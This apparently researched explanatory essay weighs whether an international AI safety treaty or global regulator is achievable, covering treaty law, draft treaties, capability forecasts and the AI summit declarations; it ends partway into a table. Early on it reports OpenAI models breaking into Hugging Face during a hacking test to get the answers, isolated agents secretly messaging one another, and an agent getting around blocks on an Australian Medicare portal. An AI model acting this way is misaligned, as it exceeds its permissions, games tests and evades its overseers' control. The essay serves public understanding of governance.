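# Is an international AI safety treaty or global regulator achievable soon, and what could be done in the meantime?

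## What is being asked, and the background needed to answer it

An international AI safety treaty would be a written agreement between states, legally binding on those that consent to it, that restricts how companies and governments develop frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). A global regulator would be a standing organisation with authority over that development. Neither exists. Since 2023, governments have signed declarations on AI safety that create political expectations but no legal duty, and the United Nations has appointed a scientific panel on AI. No agreement in force limits what a developer may train or how much computing power it may use.

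Whether such an agreement could exist within a few years is a separate question from what governments and companies could do without one, and someone pessimistic about a treaty may still be hopeful about other measures. Many supporters of a treaty have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Since September 2026, however, the US government has used "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general, so when American officials speak of a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, they mean talks about AI.

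### Why AI safety is an international problem

The argument for an international treaty or regulator starts with the fact that harm from AI can cross borders. A model trained in one country can act over networks that reach every other.

Two incidents in 2026 gave this some substance. In July OpenAI (2026) disclosed what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", in which its own models, during an internal test of hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to get the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that examined the incident alongside OpenAI, found that roughly 1,200 agents (models that act on their own over many steps) that should have worked in isolation had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack. This is why VOA reported nearly 700 agents, while Axios,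 in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), gave both figures. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so this incident was largely American. The other was plainly international. On 18 June an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around the blocks on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, as Information Age reported in *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

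The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had opened patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. This delay caused more anger than the breach itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have since told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report such breaches, and acknowledged that for now they decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, as The Standard reported in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese plans to introduce a law in 2027, along with a safety regulator that can penalise companies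 that fail to give rapid notice, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Such a law would work only on developers that want to do business in Australia. On 21 September, Australia also joined more than 20 other countries in backing a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier AI.

Each state fears falling behind if it restrains its own developers. Washington and Beijing both regard AI as a strategic asset. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This makes negotiation difficult, because the leader does not want to give up its lead and the follower expects to close the gap, so a freeze at today's levels appeals to neither. The leader also cannot be sure of keeping its lead, since forecasters at the AI Futures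 Project think China could probably steal the method for training a highly advanced US model, and perhaps the model itself.

Finally, most frontier AI comes from those same two countries. The UN panel's first report, which Reuters summarised in The Standard, put the US share of the computing power (or compute) in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75%, and China's at 15%. This is a rough measure, since it counts large machines and not the models that companies train on them, but it suggests that a treaty between the two governments could cover about 90% of that hardware, while one among all other countries would cover only about 10%. Other countries still have some influence, particularly the middle powers, which have enough market or industrial weight to affect AI rules. But the panel also found that most countries, including advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most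 capable new models, so their governments will struggle to know what to ask for.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, itself a treaty, sets out most of the rules on treaties. Delegates negotiate and adopt a text, and states then sign it. Signing usually obliges a state only to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state consents to be bound by the terms when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its legislature. The US Constitution requires the president to get the agreement of two thirds of the senators present, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides. Ratification can come years after signing, or never. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 and has not ratified it.

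A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force. Its text sets the condition for this, usually a number of ratifications. Much of the political dispute over an AI treaty would be about this condition. If any 40 ratifications were enough, the treaty could take effect without the United States and China, which hold nine tenths of the top-end compute. If the text required both countries to ratify, either could keep it from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. Governments can avoid this wait by agreeing to apply a treaty provisionally. They ran the world trading system this way for more than four decades, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade.

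A state can also join a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or changes the effect of particular provisions for that state. A treaty may forbid reservations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does for its articles. An AI treaty built around one central limit would presumably need the same rule, since a party that opted out of the limit would have agreed to very little. Some treaties also let a party withdraw. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows this on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised the party's supreme interests, and North Korea gave notice in January 2003.

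A treaty binds only the states that join it. An AI treaty would reach companies such as OpenAI, or DeepSeek in China, through the national laws that put it into effect, so legislatures would still have work to do after it entered into force. Negotiators who are short of time sometimes choose a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves specific duties to later protocols. This kind of treaty can be signed sooner, but it postpones the limits, which are the main purpose of a treaty on frontier AI.

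### Four things that people call a global body for AI

Proposals for "a global body for AI" group together organisations with very different powers, and distinguishing between them clears up much of the confusion about whether such a body is achievable.

| Kind of body | What it does | Where its power stops | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Assesses the evidence and publishes a common account of it | It prescribes no policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) |
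| Standard-setting body | Writes rules for governments to put into their own law, and reviews whether they have done so | It cannot legislate for a government that refuses | Financial Action Task Force, on money laundering |
| Inspectorate | Visits sites, checks records and reports violations | It leaves the response to others | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| Regulator that can forbid | Grants or refuses permission for an activity | It has no hold on states outside its treaty | International Seabed Authority, on deep-sea mining |

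In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. Their scientific consensus-building model corresponds to the panel, and the UN now has one for AI. Their policy and regulatory coordination model corresponds to the standard-setting body. Their model for enforcing standards or restrictions covers both the inspectorate and the regulator that can forbid, which have to be considered separately when judging feasibility.

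IAEA inspectors can establish that a state has broken its nuclear commitments, but the agency's board then reports the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. An "IAEA for AI" that worked the same way could reveal that a government was hiding a training run, which would be very valuable, but it could not stop the run. The Seabed Authority is closer to a true regulator, since under its treaty nobody may mine the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction without a contract from it. But the United States never joined that treaty, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences for mining there under US law. People who say that a global AI regulator is impossible usually have this kind of body in mind, and their objection is much weaker against a panel or a standard-setter.

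The other four models in the review are political consensus-building and norm-setting (the work of groups such as the G7), stabilisation and emergency response, international joint research, and the distribution of benefits or access. These four do not regulate anyone and matter mainly as interim measures. For example, an agreed channel for warning of AI accidents is a small form of emergency response, and an offer of access to AI could persuade states with little compute to accept limits. One organisation can also combine functions, as the IAEA does by both inspecting nuclear sites and promoting civil nuclear technology.

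Creating a new institution is one of several routes that Maas and Villalobos consider, along with national laws that have effects abroad, applying existing international law to AI, and adapting existing organisations. They caution that states have recently tended to extend existing institutions rather than create new ones, and that US policy has been moving from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Even a scientific panel may need time to earn authority. One critic they cite notes that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC.

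### How soon is soon

The deadline for a treaty depends on what it must precede. Many supporters want one in place before AI research is automated, because AI that improves AI could advance faster than diplomats can negotiate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast for the AI Futures Project that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

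Lifland and colleagues' biggest single piece of evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up attributable to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 at less than 4%. They then projected forward in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending what staff report about how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, has a median of February 2027. These dates fall within about a year and a half of one another, but more than one of the methods starts from the same METR figure, so the agreement is weaker support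 than it looks.

METR also measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. That is about tenfold growth a year. If this continued through a two-year negotiation, the length would grow from 27 hours to some 2,700 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person.

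Whether it will continue is disputed. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued in November that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmarks imply. He reports that OpenAI's internal task length, measured at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. He thinks this is because benchmarks favour work that a machine can grade as right or wrong, and most work is messier. This is a good reason to distrust the 2,700-hour figure. It is weaker evidence against the 2027 forecast, because Naam has little data from Anthropic, whose speed-up was the main reason the forecasters changed their estimate.

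Their dates have also moved a lot. Around the turn of the year, the same group had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034, and its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave "around 2030" as his own prediction, as The Independent reported in *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'*. By April, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace all of a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A government that had planned around any of these dates would have had to change its plans within months.

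If the November forecast is right, a treaty to govern the first superhuman AI researcher would have to bind the United States and China before the end of 2027. That is about a year away, which is very quick by the standards of past treaties. If Naam is right, or if last winter's dates were, negotiators may have several years. It is therefore reasonable to take "soon" to mean in force by the end of 2028. That date allows for the slowest of the November methods and some slippage, without relying on the longest estimates. By the November forecast, even 2028 would be late, though a late treaty could still govern later systems.

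The forecast also assumes that nobody slows down much. Pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safeguards can keep up, would change the dates. Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement after it. On that view, the interim measures help determine whether a treaty signed in 2028 arrives in time. The speed of the technology also affects how a treaty should be drafted. Three months' notice of withdrawal may have been tolerable for reactors and enrichment plants, but at METR's doubling rate, the length of tasks the best AI models can handle would nearly double in that time.

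## What the draft treaties would require

Several groups have published fairly detailed proposals for an AI treaty, although skeptics often object that nobody can say what one would contain. One group has written a complete text of fifteen articles, with definitions, deadlines and a withdrawal clause.

Supporters of a treaty also reply that negotiators rarely begin with the details. Governments that open trade talks agree that they want more trade, and they learn each other's limits by bargaining. The nuclear powers shared the aim of avoiding nuclear war and pursued it through several separate treaties. By contrast, governments wanted different things from the pandemic agreement that members of the World Health Organization proposed in 2021, from vaccine sharing to secure supply chains, and the result commits them to very little. On this view, the parties first need a common aim and some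 way to check on one another, and they can work out the wording afterwards.

Treaties seem to depend heavily on a common aim, and the published AI proposals do not share one. Some would stop any model that auditors judge too dangerous, some would stop superintelligence altogether, and one would only slow its development.

### A threshold that triggers audits

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and recommended a "conditional" treaty. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than a set amount of compute. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would examine the model at intervals during its development and have access to its inner workings as well as its answers. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. Accredited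 private firms would audit the developer's security and management, and cloud companies would report how much compute each customer used. The rules would ideally cover military models too, and the treaty could work only if both the United States and China joined.

Almost every proposal uses a compute threshold of this kind. More training compute tends to make a model more capable, and chips are physical goods from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can count them. There is much less agreement on where to set the threshold. Researchers measure training compute in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare start at thresholds from 10²¹ to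 10²⁵, a ten-thousandfold range. Scholefield and colleagues leave the choice to the safety institutes, which could also revise it.

The audits are the weaker part. The UK's institute has said its tests cannot certify a model as safe. The researcher Luca Righetti, whose argument Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that fails a test of some dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model may answer biology questions well and still be no help to an amateur trying to build a weapon. The burden of proof therefore matters, but the recommendations are unclear about it. One sentence says the institutes must be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, while the next says the pause follows only if they determine that it does. Because the tests are immature, an institute will often be unsure, and the first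 wording would then stop a model that the second would allow.

### A ceiling on training

The complete text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose leaders argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would cap the computation used in training, whether or not a model looks dangerous. It would be illegal to train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or to use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to open its code and data to inspectors and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese official at the site, either of whom could refuse. Below 10²², anyone could train freely.

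This ceiling is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but training another on that scale would legally require a special exemption. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they limit training compute instead because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

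The chip rules are meant to make the ceiling enforceable. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Governments would have 120 days after entry into force to find these clusters, move them if necessary and register them. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. The limit is 16 because that many H100s, running at half speed, could secretly reach the supervised range of 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach the forbidden range of 10²⁴.

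That margin would shrink, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, what takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 1.2×10²² in four years, and the 16 undeclared chips could do it in nine days. A single invention can also save a lot of compute at once. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched about two years of such progress.

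This is why the draft would restrict research as well. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the text, would restrict work on better training methods for frontier models, ways to spread training over scattered or consumer hardware, alternatives to machine learning, and faster chips. Officials would monitor some of this research and ban the rest. They could interview scientists, track where former AI researchers work and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but argue that the burden would fall on few people, since probably only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills. The arithmetic supports restricting research, because a compute cap without research limits would have to fall every year until it reached equipment that ordinary people own.

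Enforcement would start with sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans. If those failed, or in an emergency, a party could sabotage, seize or bomb the equipment of anyone, including a state outside the agreement, if it had credible evidence that they were working towards superintelligence. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and a council would review each action afterwards.

In the earlier version, that council had 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and decided most matters by majority vote. The later version gives the initial seats to the United States and China alone, and the council acts only when both agree. This is more realistic, since neither country would let a majority of others rule on its AI programme, but it also means that either could block a finding against itself. If one cheated, the other could respond only with its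 own sanctions and weapons, much as it would without a treaty, though it would have better information about what its rival was doing.

### Twenty years, or until 2040

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge and two colleagues associated with the campaign group ControlAI, has three phases, beginning with a 20-year moratorium on superintelligence. In this phase, states would ban AI that improves other AI or can escape the environment it runs in. They would also license models above a certain size and require developers to show that a model's behaviour has predictable bounds. Independent national regulators could stop training runs, permanently revoke licences, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. The second phase would build international institutions, and the third would allow powerful AI under their control.

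A red-teaming exercise, which looks for ways a plan could fail, tested the first phase against Chinese politics and found four weaknesses. China's regulators answer to the Communist Party, so a treaty cannot rely on their independence. Local governments tend to protect companies that bring them growth, as Hebei and Shandong did when they under-reported pollution in the 2010s. A laboratory could train several models below the licensing threshold and merge them. Once China can make enough advanced chips of its own, it will lose less by breaking the agreement.

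The first two points are drafting faults that negotiators could fix. China's civil nuclear industry already combines state-run regulators with international inspectors, and its record is good by most accounts. Merging models to evade a threshold could happen in any country. The last point is the most serious, and it also applies to the United States, which needs the agreement less than any other country because it already has the chips.

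The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts the previous section described, published its own plan in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan recommends delaying superintelligence to 2040 through a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China as part of a wider deal among the major powers. Several companies in several countries would continue developing AI, but slowly, and would disclose everything except their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

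| | Conditional treaty | MIRI's agreement | *A Narrow Path*, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Continuing to develop a model above the threshold once auditors find its risk unacceptable | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that advances frontier AI | Superintelligence for 20 years, self-improving AI, large models without a licence |
| Who must join | The United States and China at least | The United States and China first, then as many states as possible; states outside lose access to AI chips | States in general, through their own laws and a treaty |
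| Who inspects | Safety institutes, with accredited private auditors | An international technical body, alongside American and Chinese inspectors | Independent national regulators |
| What happens to violators | The state halts the model; the proposal sets no penalty for a state | Sanctions, then sabotage, seizure or military strikes | Regulators end projects, prosecute people and dissolve companies |
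| How a party leaves | No clause | 12 months' notice, with its large chip clusters removed or disabled | Plans for states that break away come only in the second phase |

### The case for a ban

Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues for a ban in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026). Miotti contends that superintelligence differs in kind from other AI because no human could control it, so slowing its development only postpones the danger. Because it threatens every country wherever it is built, Miotti argues that a national ban has to come with an international one, starting with bilateral agreements. Other AI development could continue. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti adds that governments should not wait for another warning.

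Miotti also wrote "We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence", which Persuasion magazine published in June 2026. Some listings credit the essay to the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who also writes for Persuasion, but *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply published there, names Miotti as the author.

Scher and colleagues also argue from ordinary risk management. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a one in ten chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform people at every task. Nuclear regulators and others act against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. Most respondents put the chance below one in ten, but the argument depends only on enough informed people thinking the danger is real. A regulator would not license a reactor if 38% of engineers thought the same about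 it.

Miotti's claim that slowing down achieves nothing is harder to accept. MIRI's ban is also temporary, and is meant to give researchers time to learn how to make superintelligence safe. The AI Futures Project wants a delay to 2040 for the same reason. The two plans differ mainly in what happens if time runs out before researchers succeed, since development would continue under the slowdown but remain stopped under the ban.

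The Persuasion reply disputes the premise, arguing that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities with no common scale and that self-improving systems level off, as nearly all real processes do. It adds that a ban could deprive humanity of tools it needs against pandemics, asteroids and climate change. The point about levelling off is true, but a process can level off well above human ability. The loss of useful tools is a stronger objection. MIRI's draft allows exemptions for medical and other narrow AI, but a general model that could design a universal vaccine would probably exceed the ceiling. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, and also that the agreement would give up America's lead, risk leaks through inspections and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. Another objection is that AI could soon do the safety research itself, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and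 colleagues answer that early systems might be too weak or too untrustworthy for the work, and that betting on them would be reckless.

Some legislators now support a ban. Miotti reports that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, signed an open letter of October 2025. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (2026), the British peer Lord Hunt urged the UK to lead the effort and cited Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, as saying he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that bills to ban superintelligence appeared in Britain and the United States in September. The British bill, from the MP Alex Sobel, would also require the government to seek an international ban. According to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban,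 No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026), more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, but the government replied that it was not the right approach.

### When a limit should end, and how a state may leave

Most drafts cover the limits on AI in far more detail than how those limits would end, though the ending matters to any government deciding whether to sign. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier arms control and environmental treaties and found that none specifies when its purpose has been fulfilled. They mostly set out what happens when a dissatisfied party wants to withdraw.

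An AI limit needs more, because its purpose determines when it should end and the parties may have different purposes. Suppose one government accepts a compute cap because it fears losing control of AI, and another accepts the same cap because it fears mass unemployment. If, ten years later, researchers have solved the control problem but the labour market is still fragile, the first will want to lift the cap and the second will not. Finke therefore proposes judging any condition for relaxing a limit on four qualities, in this order of importance: whether it tracks the real risk, whether it leaves states enough freedom, whether everyone can see that it has been met, and whether it has worked before.

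No candidate does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but it isn't tied to the risk, and companies could spend the final years preparing to race. Progress in safety research tracks the risk best, but experts would dispute whether there had been enough. A year without serious AI accidents is easy to observe, but it is little evidence about models the treaty has kept anyone from building.

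Finke proposes agreeing the limits first and the conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the parties could not accept them by then, they could agree to extend the limits by two years or let them end. This makes the agreement easier to sign, but a government that wants to resume the race could simply reject every proposal and wait. Keeping the limits in force until the parties agreed otherwise would remove that incentive, though fewer states might join.

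Finke recommends allowing members to withdraw only for extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement suddenly obtains enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time the data centre was finished. If no outside country could obtain that many chips, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

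MIRI's draft sets a 12-month notice period because Scher and colleagues worry instead about what the departing state might do. During those months, the state would have to give up its large chip clusters and chip-making machines or let inspectors disable them. Afterwards it would still face military action if it worked on superintelligence, so leaving would not restore the freedom it gave up by joining. These terms make sense if one country's superintelligence could kill everyone, but it is hard to imagine the US Senate or China's leaders agreeing to them while they doubt that premise.

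The conditional treaty has no withdrawal clause. Under the Vienna Convention, a party may leave such a treaty only if all the others consent, the parties intended to allow withdrawal, or the treaty's nature implies a right to withdraw. Although the draft is meant to be the moderate option, it would therefore be quite hard to leave.

### Which clauses could come first

Most of the clauses that governments could agree on within months would not limit anyone's AI. Scher and colleagues' staged plan includes a hotline between Washington and Beijing, a joint declaration by the two heads of state, a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals, and advance notice of very large training runs. Scholefield and colleagues would add security audits of developers, identity checks on cloud customers and compulsory reports of AI incidents, all of which a government can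 impose at home without waiting for other countries. The two sides could also exchange lists of their largest data centres. This would reveal little, because sites with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide and intelligence services can probably find those with 10,000.

Negotiators could settle on a compute threshold fairly quickly once they shared an aim, but they would then need someone to change it as methods improve. MIRI's draft lets the head of the technical body tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency. After 30 days, the American and Chinese governments must both approve the change. Legislatures may take a long time to delegate even that much authority.

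The remaining clauses would take years to put into effect. Tamper-resistant chips that report their own use would let inspectors leave the data centres, but Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that developing the chips would take two to five years, with more time needed to build or retrofit them. Research bans would require new criminal or civil penalties in every member state. In the United States, they would also raise a constitutional question that the courts have left open since 1979, when the government dropped its case against a magazine that planned to publish how the hydrogen bomb works. The clause on military strikes may take longest, because each government would have to accept in advance that a rival could lawfully attack its data centres.

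## The summit declarations, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Researchers and campaigners wrote the drafts above, but the best record of what governments will sign is the declarations from the AI summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Every summit ended with at least one non-binding declaration. Bletchley's had 29 signatories and New Delhi's had 92, but the passages about dangerous AI shrank after Seoul, and the New Delhi text has none.

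### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, called the first meeting the AI Safety Summit. The hosts capped attendance at 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), and New Zealand joined almost a year later.

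The Bletchley Declaration begins with AI in daily life and familiar problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content. It then turns to frontier AI, which it says could do substantial harm through deliberate misuse or through unintended problems of control, because a model's behaviour departs from what humans want. The signatories are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they see potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". China and the United States both endorsed this wording. The text does not mention extinction or superintelligence.

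The promises are much weaker than the warning. Most of the verbs, such as "affirm", "recognise", "welcome" and "note", only express an opinion. The signatories use "resolve" four times, to promise to work together, deepen their cooperation on frontier risks, support a network of safety research and keep up a global dialogue. On frontier risks they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total, and the signatories twice allow for differences in "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They say developers have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only "encourage" them to be open about their plans. No government promised to test a model, block one or report anything to the others.

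This looseness probably explains much of why China and the United States both signed. Each could classify risks under its own laws, so neither had to accept the other's way of regulating. President Biden had signed his executive order on AI two days earlier, and the declaration asked for nothing beyond it. In October, China had published its Global AI Governance Initiative, which, like the declaration, gave weight to the needs of developing countries. The declaration mentions human rights but not democracy.

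China's attendance also depended on Sunak, who kept his invitation open although his predecessor, Liz Truss, publicly urged him to withdraw it. But the invitation did not cover the second day's smaller meeting, where ten governments and the EU discussed model testing with the leading companies. The United States and China therefore agreed on a description of the danger, while the practical work went ahead among American allies and partners.

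The signatories did most of what they had resolved to do, and could do it without restricting any company. The UK set up its AI Safety Institute, as a minister told the UK Parliament, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led a report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. The governments met again within seven months.

### Seoul, May 2024

The second meeting dropped "safety" from its name and was called the AI Seoul Summit. It produced three government texts, which the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) sets out in full. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed two of them, a declaration that treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals and a statement of intent to cooperate on safety science. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed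 the third, a longer statement.

The ministers wrote of "severe" risks where the Bletchley signatories had written "catastrophic", but they described the danger more concretely than any other summit text. They said a model could pose a severe risk by giving meaningful help to non-state groups trying to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons. It could also do so by evading human oversight, for example by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

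The ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds beyond which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless mitigated, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France. In *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the UK government described this as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", which is stronger than what the ministers signed. Still, it was the closest any summit came to the audit trigger in the conditional treaty, although the ministers based their thresholds on what a model can do, whereas the treaty's draft uses compute.

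China sent officials and companies to Seoul and took part in the ministers' discussions, but did not sign the ministers' statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, are also missing from the ministers' list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. The call to promote "democratic values", which Beijing is unlikely to have welcomed, does not explain China's absence from that list, because the phrase appears in the leaders' declaration but not in the ministers' statement.

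The next declaration, from Paris, did not include the thresholds. The governments there commended the earlier summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but did not mention the proposals due by then. Companies did better. Sixteen had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and CSIS found that many had done so, though none presented its framework at the Paris summit.

### Paris, February 2025

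President Emmanuel Macron wanted optimism about AI and investment in France, and named the third meeting the AI Action Summit. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, and France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion. Fifty-eight states, the EU and the African Union Commission signed the final statement, according to the list published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), while CSIS counts 61 signatories. The statement covers the digital divide, jobs, energy use and a new platform for AI in the public interest.

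The Paris summit statement of February 2025 has one paragraph on safety, which is three sentences long. The only risk that the signatories promise there to "keep addressing" is the risk to "information integrity", roughly the spread of false content. They mention neither biological weapons nor loss of control. Most of the governments that signed the Bletchley declaration fifteen months earlier also signed this statement.

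They had also settled the text before the leaders arrived. EU governments approved it by written vote on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, as the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records. The Council filed it as a non-binding instrument.

*US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that France and India, the co-hosts, secured China's signature but not those of the United States and Britain. The United States gave no official reason, according to the Law Gazette, but CSIS relays reports that it disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A British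 government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security.

Several supporters of the earlier summits were just as disappointed. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Some European officials told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits. Days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

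### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. It was the first in the Global South, and its headline result was $200 billion of investment (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund endorsed the declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The countries include the United States, Britain and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran.

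The governments that endorsed the New Delhi declaration agreed on very little. The words "risk" and "safety" do not occur in it. The closest it comes to either is a section on "Secure and Trusted AI", which recognises the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times. The governments only "take note" of most of the new initiatives, including a charter on access to AI and a network of scientific institutions. Diplomats use this phrase to acknowledge a document without approving it. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that EU delegations received nine days earlier, is almost identical to the final version, so the governments did not negotiate the text at this summit either.

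The change in Washington's position is easy to understand. The Indian text does not mention the UN or diversity, and it treats energy as a matter of efficiency, so most of what had reportedly annoyed the Americans in Paris was gone. Britain's change is harder to explain, because its complaints about the Paris statement apply more strongly to the New Delhi one. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, had suggested that Britain's refusal in Paris might show a willingness to defend the Bletchley legacy. Britain's signature in New Delhi counts against that. At all four summits, Britain made the same choices as the United States about what to sign. A wish to stay close to Washington fits this record better than the official reason.

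| Summit | Who signed | United States | China | Severe harm in the text | Most definite promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
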